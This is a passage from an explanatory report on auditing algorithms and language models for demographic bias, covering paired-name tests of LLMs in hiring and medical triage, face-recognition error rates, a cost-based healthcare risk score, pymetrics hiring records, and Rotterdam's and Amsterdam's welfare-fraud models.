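If d is 5.8%, as it was for GPT-3.5-turbo, an auditor needs about 4,500 pairs to detect a gap of one percentage point. Comparing unrelated applicants would take about 39,000 people in each group if the model selected roughly half of them. The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, so an auditor who uses the same advertisement in several pairs may need more.

### What to change and what to hold fixed

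Auditors often use names to signal group membership because they can change a name and keep the rest of the file the same. But a model may respond to a particular name for reasons unrelated to the group. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, for example, Young and Matthews (2026) gave models the same cases of acute pain under different names. Gemma 3 12B rated the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of white men. On a scale from 0 to 10, the difference averaged 0.13 points when the white man was named Greg Baker and 0.01 when he was named Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only name used for white men, the researchers might have reported a small bias against them.

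The wording of a case can also hide a bias. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models returned that number every time. Those models could not have shown a difference between patients, whatever their biases, so the researchers removed the rating from the main tests.

Each group also has to receive the same set of files. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested models on hiring, lending and emergency triage. When they reworded the hiring instructions, applicants with Black names seemed to lose 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But in that part of the study, the Black names were on weaker applications. When the researchers compared the groups on the same applications, the effect of the rewording shrank to 0.01 points.

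Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, because software picks each word partly at random. Young and Matthews measured this noise by repeating identical prompts, and Ministral 3 14B's pain rating differed in 35% of the pairs. So if an auditor changed a patient's race and 35% of the ratings changed, that would not be evidence of bias. The auditor also has to check, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, whether the changes favour one group.

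*AgentFairBench* (2026), which presents tests for hiring, lending and triage, warns against comparing the gap between the highest and lowest of several groups with the gap between just two. Even if no groups truly differ, the expected gap between the highest and lowest of eight equally noisy averages is about 2.5 times the expected gap between two.

### Gender Shades and face recognition

Some systems are hard to test in pairs. When *Gender Shades* was published in 2018, nobody could easily change the skin tone in a photograph without altering the rest of the face. For that paper, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru instead compared error rates between groups. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled each by skin type and gender, and ran them through software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that classified faces as male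 or female. The error rate was below 1% for lighter-skinned men and as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

All three companies released new versions within seven months. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in a 2019 follow-up, *Actionable Auditing*, and added two companies that the first audit had not named. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | First audit | Follow-up |
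|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

Bad publicity probably pushed the named companies to improve. The comparison is not a clean experiment, though, because there are no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos. The follow-up also used the same photographs, so a company could have improved its results on them more than on other faces.

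Governments themselves test face recognition, which checks whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported results for 189 algorithms. Many wrongly matched photographs of different people 10 to 100 times more often in some demographic groups than in others, although the gaps were much smaller for some of the most accurate algorithms.

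Error rates still differ widely between demographic groups in some systems that police use. In December 2025, the British government published tests of the face search tool for the UK's national police database. At one of the lower match thresholds, searches for people who were not in the test database produced a false match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The government said it had bought a replacement that showed no statistically significant bias.

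### Job applications

Gao and colleagues tested 14 language models for racial bias and 13 of them for gender bias. The table shows the gaps for five of these models in percentage points. A positive number means the model favoured white applicants or men.

| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
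| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | 0.11 |

The largest gaps in the reverse direction were 3.01 points in favour of Black applicants for Llama-3.1-8B and 5.80 points in favour of women for Claude 3 Haiku. None of the models released in 2024 or later significantly favoured white applicants or men, and both gaps for GPT-5.4-mini could be due to chance. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023, so the study cannot show that models of that period generally favoured white men.

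Vohra and Ravikiran found even less evidence of bias. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applicants in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between white applicants and another group remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants overall. They shortlisted Black applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than white applicants (95% confidence interval from 0.5 points less often to 0.2 points more often), but rated them 0.047 points higher.

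To check that the method could detect a bias, the researchers planted disparities in the triage rankings. The method measured a planted effect of 0.50 as 0.48, but it could not reliably distinguish effects of 0.10 or less from zero. Their ranking results are therefore more reliable for hiring, where they collected extra data, than for lending and triage.

An applicant's position in the list mattered at least as much as race in their data. Applicants listed first gained 0.11 places in the ranking. This was about twice the largest demographic effect on the same outcome, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. An employer can remove this advantage by shuffling the list, but an auditor who always lists white applicants first would mistake it for racial bias.

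When the four applications in a ranking were identical apart from names, every model declared a tie every time, and when the researchers asked what the request was for, the models identified it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. The models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties do not show a hidden racial preference. To get informative rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran made the comparison less obvious by mixing applications of different quality.

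These results are hard to reconcile with the gaps of up to 12 points that Karvonen and Marks found in hiring when they added realistic details about a company. The newer study's short, plain prompts may partly explain the difference. The wording of job advertisements can also shift the results in either direction. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), inclusive language led models to favour non-white candidates, while language about cultural fit led models to penalise them.

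### Medical cases

*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a review of earlier studies, described demographic bias in these models as pervasive. One of the largest tests since then gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models also recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups.

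Some of the same researchers later got nearly opposite results. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 invented cases of dizziness and collected 2.04 million responses. Each case appeared without a description of the patient and with 33 different descriptions. Compared with the cases without a description, the models recommended mental health referrals 12.2 percentage points less often for Black transgender women and 7.7 points less often for homeless patients. They recommended brain scans 4.0 points more often for low-income patients. The two studies used different sets of models and cases, so neither result refutes the other, but a hospital could not use either to predict what its own system would do. The differences shrank when the dizziness cases contained clearer diagnostic information, so tests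 on ambiguous cases may exaggerate the bias in routine ones.

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested whether five models rated a case's urgency differently when the patient's gender and first name were swapped, using cases based on about 9,300 real visits to a Boston emergency department. The rating changed in 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1-Nano, the lowest rate, and 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super, the highest. In the pairs where DeepSeek-V3.1's rating changed, the woman got the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the man. Nemotron's changes, however, went almost equally in both directions, with men slightly more likely to get the less urgent rating. A model can therefore be very sensitive to gender, or simply unstable, without consistently disadvantaging women.

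Young and Matthews found almost no bias in how models handled pain. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, using six cases of their own and 50 written by a clinician, and collected 58,080 responses. None of the 1,386 comparisons with white men was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They could rule out differences of more than about a quarter of a point in pain ratings on the clinician's cases. Their evidence on opioids was weaker, and they could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in the first part of the study.

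Six differences remained statistically significant after a less strict correction within individual models, and all favoured Black patients. With reasoning switched on, for example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to white men. The choice of model made far more difference. For the same white male patients, one model recommended the high dose in 6% of responses and another in 93%.

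### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in their models, cases and outcomes, but the cue used to signal group membership can also change the result. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues tested this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026). They gave Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 a total of 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice. In one, a worker in New Hampshire who gets no overtime pay asks whether the employer is breaking the law. The researchers indicated the user's race with a first name, African American dialect, earlier conversations with a chatbot, or an explicit label.

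They then measured how each sign changed the answer to each question. Different lists of Black names changed the answers in almost the same way, with a correlation of 0.99, but the correlation between dialect and the other signs of Black identity was only 0.49. By contrast, the correlation between Black and white users identified in the same way was 0.98. On legal questions, Llama was less likely to give Black users a favourable answer, and the size of the gap depended on the sign. For GPT-5.2, some signs suggested an advantage for Black users and others a disadvantage.

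Names and dialect carry information besides race. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that they cannot separate race from the social class that a name suggests, and *AgentFairBench* reports that its Hispanic names do not isolate race. Dialect changes the wording of the question. An explicit label avoids these problems but may prompt a more careful answer, because developers train models to be cautious about race and gender. Auditors concerned about names in a hiring system should test names, and those concerned about patients' speech should test dialect, but they should not treat either test as a measure of racial bias in general.

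The content of the prompt also affects the results. In Young and Matthews' triage study, asking models to reason step by step increased the share of changed answers for four of the five models and lowered agreement with human triage for all five. Removing the patient's name, age and gender cut the share of changed answers from 11.7% to 0.5% for Gemini-3-Flash, about the same as when an identical case was repeated. But when the researchers put only age back, DeepSeek-V3.1 again gave women the less urgent rating more often, by a ratio of 1.25. Other wording changes may have no effect. Vohra and Ravikiran found none from two rewordings of their hiring instructions after correcting the mismatch between groups.

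### Testing a product

Most of these studies tested a model through a simple prompt. A product may add hidden instructions, software that extracts text from files, memory of earlier conversations and a decision threshold, and any of these could create or remove a disparity. Even a single setting can change the results. When Young and Matthews switched on reasoning in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, its pain ratings for the clinician's cases rose by 0.35 to 0.38 points and it offered opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often. An auditor should therefore test the exact configuration that a hospital or employer uses.

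*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The test used 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions, for 960 responses. The patient's race and sex had no significant effect, but the test was too small to rule out clinically important differences. The product also underestimated the urgency of 52% of true emergencies, so even equal treatment would not make its advice reliable.

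A test of the product still leaves out the people who act on its recommendations. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found four studies of these tools in real use. None compared the tools' accuracy or safety between demographic groups, although two had collected enough demographic data to do so.

### Cheaper tests and help from the public

Auditors can use fewer queries by choosing each one in light of the earlier answers. Hartmann and colleagues' method needed far fewer queries on a classifier with a planted bias, but did less well on a commercial model, GPT-4.1-mini. They had the model identify people's occupations from about 50,000 short biographies and measured how much better it did for one gender than the other. Their method needed 340 queries to bring the estimate's average error down to 0.02, compared with 1,748 for random sampling balanced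 across groups. It needed 148 queries to reach an error of 0.05, compared with 212 for random sampling, and was less accurate than random sampling during the first 100 to 120 queries.

The true gaps in that test were only about 0.02 to 0.045. An auditor who stopped at an average error of 0.02, which is as large as the smallest gap, might not know whether any gap existed. The method also requires retraining its stand-in models repeatedly, which takes computing time that small organisations may not have.

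An auditor who chooses queries efficiently must still decide which biases to look for. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, used software to search widely and then asked the public what mattered. They had GPT-5.4 play 20 characters from each of several racial, gender or political groups, and gave every character the same choice in an everyday situation. All the non-binary characters, for instance, made their own name tags instead of taking preprinted ones. The search produced 506 situations in which the groups' choices differed significantly.

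The software made up to four attempts to find a difference for each of 804 combinations of activity and type of group, and it kept a result if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. Even if there were no real differences, this procedure could yield about 150 cases. But when the researchers reran 306 of the cases on two other models, the groups' choices fell in the same order more than 90% of the time, so most of the differences are probably real. However, they are differences in how a model portrays people, and an agent that stereotypes a character may still treat a real user fairly.

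The researchers then showed pairs of cases to 500 American adults, who made 8,010 choices about which case more urgently needed a review. On repeated pairs, participants chose the same case only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance, though some cases stood out when the researchers combined all the choices. Participants prioritized high-stakes situations and cases where every member of a group acted alike. Many judged a case by whether it seemed realistic. When female characters were more likely to sound an alarm at a stranger's visit, one participant objected to the stereotype and another thought it fitted women. Crowds can therefore suggest biases that an auditor has overlooked, but they may dismiss a bias because they share it.

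### From a changed answer to its cause

A well-designed paired test is an experiment, so it can show that changing a name changed a model's answers in the cases tested. An auditor can also separate the effects of different inputs, which may differ even between models with a similar bias. Young and Matthews found that changing only the stated gender made DeepSeek-V3.1 rate women as less urgent more often than men, by a ratio of 1.57. In Gemini-3-Flash, changing only the gender shifted ratings in no consistent direction, and the disadvantage to women appeared only when the name changed too.

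Some outside auditors cannot submit made-up applications and have only a company's real applicants and their rankings. A gap between men's and women's rankings may then reflect differences in education or experience. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* proposes testing whether the ranking still depends on gender after accounting for such inputs. This test can reveal an unexplained disparity, but the auditor still has to decide which inputs are legitimate.

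Neither method can trace the bias to the training data, because different causes can produce the same answers. A hiring model might favour men because past managers did, because the people who rated its draft answers did, or because the employer added a hidden instruction. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training explain why newer models stopped favouring white applicants. That is plausible, but the newer models also differ from GPT-3.5-turbo in data, size and design. Testing the explanation would require comparing versions of one model that differ only in post-training, and for most commercial models only the developer has those.

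## Studies with internal records, data or code

A few researchers and journalists have obtained records, code or working models that most outside auditors lack. They have used this access to study a US healthcare algorithm, a hiring software vendor, and two Dutch models for detecting welfare fraud.

### A healthcare algorithm that predicted costs

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose who gets them. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools.

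The researchers worked with a large academic hospital that used the tool, and had no contact with its manufacturer until they had finished their analysis. The hospital's data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015, all with insurance. It included each patient's risk score, the insurance claims behind the score, the outcome the model was meant to predict, and medical records showing how ill patients actually were. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk automatically qualified for the programme, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

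Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney disease.

This happened because the model's target was a patient's cost in the coming year, which the health system treated as a measure of how much help the patient needed. Sicker patients usually cost more, but among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the difficulty of getting to appointments on a low income, doctors' differing perceptions of Black patients, and Black patients' lower trust in the health system. A Black patient could therefore have the same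 predicted cost, and so the same score, as a healthier white patient.

To find out how many places this affected, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and white patients at the threshold were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure measures the size of the gap, but a better model might not reach it, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which a model would have to predict.

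The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. None of the models received the patient's race. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
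| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Because the training method and inputs stayed the same, this is good evidence that the choice of target caused much of the disparity. The manufacturer then repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients of its own and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the target to a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

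The new target may have its own label bias. A count of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed ones, and people who see doctors less often have fewer chances to be diagnosed. If Black patients saw doctors less often, the study may have underestimated how much sicker they were.

### Why ordinary checks would have missed the problem

A test of the model's accuracy would not have revealed a problem, because its scores were well calibrated for cost for both Black and white patients. At the median risk score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. The Society of Actuaries also judged accuracy by how well tools predicted costs when it evaluated ten of the most widely used ones, including this one.

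The list of inputs would not have helped an auditor either. It included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs, all of which seem relevant to a patient's health. Race was not on the list, so an auditor could not have run a paired test by changing it. A tool such as SHAP might have shown that past costs had a large effect on the score, but that would be expected of a model that predicts costs. The problem was that the health system treated predicted costs as a measure of how much care patients needed.

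A comparison of selection rates would have been misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so the selection rates were about 4.5% for Black patients and 2.8% for white patients. The impact ratio for white patients is 0.63, which would have suggested bias against them under the four-fifths rule. Only the medical records showed that Black patients needed the help even more often than their higher selection rate reflected.

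The doctors who made the final decisions had access to much of this information, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random from among those with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

### Four million job applications

In hiring, internal records have shown that an audit's result can depend on how the auditor groups the decisions. The company pymetrics screened job applicants with short online games it designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model scored applicants from 0 to 1, and those below 0.5 received a "do not recommend", which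 usually meant that the employer considered them no further.

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the company's records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which comfortably passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a similar analysis and also found no disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny.

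But pooling different jobs can hide a disparity. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job.

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 42 of 60 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 1.00 |
| Finance | 8 of 40 (20%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 0.40 |
| Both together | 50 of 100 (50%) | 54 of 100 (54%) | 0.93 |

Most of the Black applicants applied for the warehouse job, where the model recommends most people, which raises their overall recommendation rate and hides the large gap in finance. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a Stanford HAI summary by the same researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs.

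When Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately, they found many disparities. They included only positions where at least 30 applicants had given their race, which left 772 for the analysis of Black applicants. In 136 of these, or 17.6%, the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They then corrected for the number of tests, to keep false alarms to about 5% of flagged positions, and 82 positions remained, or 10.6%. For Asian applicants, the figure was 47 of 883 positions, or 5.3%.

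The affected positions attracted 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have advanced. For Asian applicants, the figure was 29,320.

The analysis by position is closer to the federal guidelines' job-by-job approach. A pooled figure describes the vendor's business as a whole, but people apply for particular jobs. This matters for New York City's audit law because the city's official example appears to merge data from several employers.

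### What the pymetrics records leave out

About 60% of applicants had no race on record, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the total adverse impact. They probably did undercount the people affected, because the count leaves out everyone who did not give their race. But the 10.6% figure could be too high or too low if the people who gave their race scored differently from those who didn't.

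The study also does not establish what caused the disparities. The researchers had the applicants' game data and scores, but could not see how pymetrics had developed each model. The models may have learned from the makeup of each client's workforce, since current employees served as the examples of success. Testing that would require retraining the models on different employees.

The researchers also did not know how well anyone performed in the job. They therefore could not say whether the models selected good employees or whether an equally useful model would have had less adverse impact, both of which a court would want to know. Stanford HAI writes in its summary that such tools "increase racial bias". This goes further than the study, which does not show whom the same employers would have rejected without the software.

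The vendor's data did allow an analysis that an audit of one employer could not provide. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received a "do not recommend" for all of them. If the decisions had been independent, with about 42% of applications failing each time, the figure would have been roughly 3%. Some employers shared a model, so an applicant who failed at one company automatically failed at another. pymetrics also reran 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants, and each of the 939 people with usable results would have passed at least 52 of the models.

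Bommasani and colleagues attribute the repeated rejections to employers' reliance on one vendor. For comparison, they used the 83,000 fictitious applications from Patrick Kline's study, where repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if employers decided independently. But Kline's team had designed its résumés to be about equally appealing, which would make repeated rejection of the same applicant less likely. Real applicants differ in ability, so several employers might independently reject the same weak candidate. Without a measure of ability, Bommasani and colleagues cannot determine how much of the pattern comes from the shared vendor.

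### An earlier audit that pymetrics passed

Five years earlier, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) had reported a favourable audit of the same company by a different team. For that audit, pymetrics gave researchers at Northeastern University access to its source code, data and documentation. The company funded the study and employed four of the paper's eight authors, although the paper states that pymetrics employees did not alter the audit's methods or results.

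The audit examined pymetrics' promise that every model would have an impact ratio of at least 0.8 before a client used it. The company tested each model on a separate set of more than 10,000 past players, with equal numbers from each racial and gender group. It retrained any model that failed and abandoned it if no version passed. The auditors confirmed that the code did this and had reasonable safeguards against mistakes and tampering. They did not need SHAP or LIME because they had the source code and training data, and the models were simple enough to interpret directly.

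The two studies could both be right, because the 2021 audit checked models on a reference group and the 2026 study looked at people who applied. Applicants for a finance job in London may play the games differently from past players in general, so a model can pass on the reference group and fail on applicants. The company also used the reference group to choose between versions of a model, so some versions would have passed partly by luck, and their ratios would tend to fall with new people.

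pymetrics also said that it continued to test its models on real applicants after clients began to use them. Those tests might have found the disparities that Bommasani and colleagues later reported, but Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues had left them outside the scope of their audit. An auditor with full access to the code can still miss a problem if the agreed questions do not cover it.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

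Public agencies also use predictive models, and in Europe journalists have obtained some of them. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to select about 1,000 of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients each year for fraud investigations. Some only had to supply documents, while investigators searched the homes of others. According to Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*, the journalists eventually obtained the source code, the trained model and most of its training data.

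The code contained a script for checking whether the model selected too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that it had never used it. The 315 inputs included caseworkers' comments on people's appearance and about 20 measures of language, which can act as proxies for ethnicity. One field stored the language a person spoke, and many people had the code "0", which the city could not explain. People with that code were more likely to get a high score.

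Age had by far the largest influence on the scores, with younger people receiving higher ones, yet the training data included only 52 people under 27. A representative sample as large as the full dataset would have included about 880. Some of the data came from anonymous tips and from investigations aimed at particular groups. About half the people in the data had broken a rule, in many cases unintentionally, compared with about 21% of a random sample of recipients.

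With a working copy of the model, the journalists could change one characteristic for everyone in the data and recalculate the scores. When they changed all the measures of Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be in the highest-risk group as people with good Dutch.

The same method helped separate the effect of a characteristic from the effects of inputs associated with it. Parents were almost 1.7 times as common in the highest-risk group as in the data overall. When the journalists changed only the number of children, giving everyone one child, the highest-risk group was 1.09 times its expected size. Most of the disparity therefore came from other inputs associated with parenthood, such as a history of relationships. For gender, by contrast, other inputs partly offset the penalty for being a woman. Women scored an average of 0.01 points higher than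 men, but changing only the gender field produced a gap of almost 0.02 points.

Changing one input in these tests can produce improbable profiles, such as a 65-year-old with a young child. More importantly, the data did not include the results of the fraud investigations, so Lighthouse Reports could not calculate error rates for any group. Women's higher scores might have reflected a real difference in rule-breaking, past investigations that focused on women, or an error in the model.

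Rotterdam's own documents showed that the model was only about 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. The city accepted the findings and said its own tests had also found bias. It had changed the inputs four times before it stopped using the model in 2021.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam set out to avoid these mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to flag new welfare applications that deserved an investigation, a job caseworkers had done until then. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 inputs that excluded gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It also consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients and advocates. The council opposed the project.

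The city had to choose a measure of fairness. It decided that the burden of unnecessary investigations should fall equally on all groups, so it compared the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged. The first model's figures, reported in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, show how much depended on that choice.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
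|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch applicants. As in the COMPAS dispute, the conflict comes from unequal base rates. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data warranted an investigation.

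The city also measured the bias of its caseworkers, which is unusual. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants, while the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch applicants. Someone who assumed that the model had copied the caseworkers would have predicted the opposite bias.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people who had warranted an investigation, it gave more weight to those with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. Among people who had not, it did the reverse. This nearly eliminated the gap in wrongful flags between the two nationality groups. But parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that gap grew.

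Amsterdam then tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers had, without being noticeably better at finding applications that warranted investigation.

Lighthouse Reports found a likely explanation for the number of mistakes, but not for why they fell on different groups. More than half of the training cases had warranted an investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applications, so the city had probably set the threshold too low.

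The difference between men and women may have been partly due to chance. Suppose the trial included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 13.6% of the men and 16.6% of the women. Chance alone would produce a relative difference of at least that size, 22%, about one time in ten. The trial may therefore have been too small to show whether the model was biased against women. It was still a poor result for the city, which had wanted evidence that the model was fair.

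The city ended the project in November 2023. It had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consulting firm, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The project manager wanted another year of testing, but conceded that the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. The work went back to the caseworkers. The city had measured their bias too, but had not corrected it.

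The entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as out of use. It still gives the favourable results from before the trial, including the claim that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry does not show that the bias returned.

### How auditors got access

The investigators obtained their material in very different ways, which affected what they could find out.

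| System | How the auditors got access | What they could examine | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare algorithm | Worked with a hospital that used it | Scores, inputs, target, costs and medical records | The manufacturer's national data, until it chose to cooperate |
| pymetrics, 2021 | Invitation from the company | Source code, data and documentation | Results for real applicants, which were outside the audit's scope |
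| pymetrics, 2026 | Contract with the company | Scores, game data and race for some applicants | Details of how the models were developed, and job performance |
| Rotterdam | Public records requests and an accidental disclosure | Code, model and training data | Results of the fraud investigations |
| Amsterdam | Public records request, then cooperation from the city | Code, model and totals for each group | Records of individual applicants |

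Obermeyer and colleagues had the most independence because they worked through a customer. They signed no confidentiality agreement and did not need the manufacturer's permission. This approach works when the customer has both the scores and good information about what happened to people afterwards, as a hospital does and an employer usually does not.

The 2026 pymetrics study depended on a contract that let the company review a paper for 30 days and remove confidential information, but not block publication. The researchers had to delete the data when the agreement ended and could not share it, so others cannot check the results without a new agreement. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will make other vendors less willing to share data or even to ask applicants about their race.

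Lighthouse Reports (2023) describes sending more than 100 requests to public bodies in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam handed over its model. The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) reports that this took about a year of negotiation. The city refused to provide the training data and sent charts of it instead, without realising that the chart files contained the data. The public got full details of the model only six years after its introduction, when the city had already stopped using it.

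Amsterdam answered a similar request immediately. Privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed the tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. This arrangement could become a model for audits of public agencies, but auditors have to trust the agency to report the results accurately. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the results, although the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

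These systems are not a representative sample. Amsterdam was open partly because it had worked hard to make its model fair, and pymetrics advertised its efforts to remove bias. Organisations with less confidence in their systems have less reason to give outsiders access. Rotterdam became the best-known European case because it released its model, and the journalists did not consider its system especially novel. The evidence also leaves out systems that no one has examined. France's social security agency told the journalists that it had never audited its own model for bias.

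Researchers therefore cannot estimate from these cases how common bias is. If the companies willing to share are also more careful, the average system may be worse than the ones auditors have seen. On the other hand, journalists and researchers have more reason to pursue and publish a case when they find a problem. Invited audits are also weaker because the company can influence the questions. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, which examined early audits of hiring systems and the incentives behind them, argues that audits will not produce accountability on their own.

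Bommasani and colleagues propose that legislators consider requiring hiring vendors to give researchers access, as the European Union already requires of very large online platforms. Auditors could then choose which systems to study, including ones their owners would prefer to keep closed.

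## How often hospitals, courts and employers check the systems they use

Researchers and journalists have examined only a handful of decision systems from the inside. Organisations that use the other systems decide whether to check them for bias, unless a law requires a check. The best figures are for US hospitals, which answer questions about these checks in a national survey. There is less public information about checks by employers in New York City, and hardly any about checks by courts.

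### Hospitals

The American Hospital Association sends a yearly survey on information technology to the chief executive of every US hospital, and the chief information officer usually answers it. Since 2023 the survey has included questions about predictive models, such as those that estimate a patient's risk of sepsis or of missing an appointment. It also includes a question about what share of these models the hospital has tested on its own patients' data.

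Paige Nong and colleagues published their analysis of the 2023 answers in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, about 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) gives the federal government's figures for both years. Every row of the table after the first shows a share of the hospitals that use predictive models.

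| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Use predictive models in electronic health records | 66% | 71% |
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested some or a few for accuracy | 17% | 11% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
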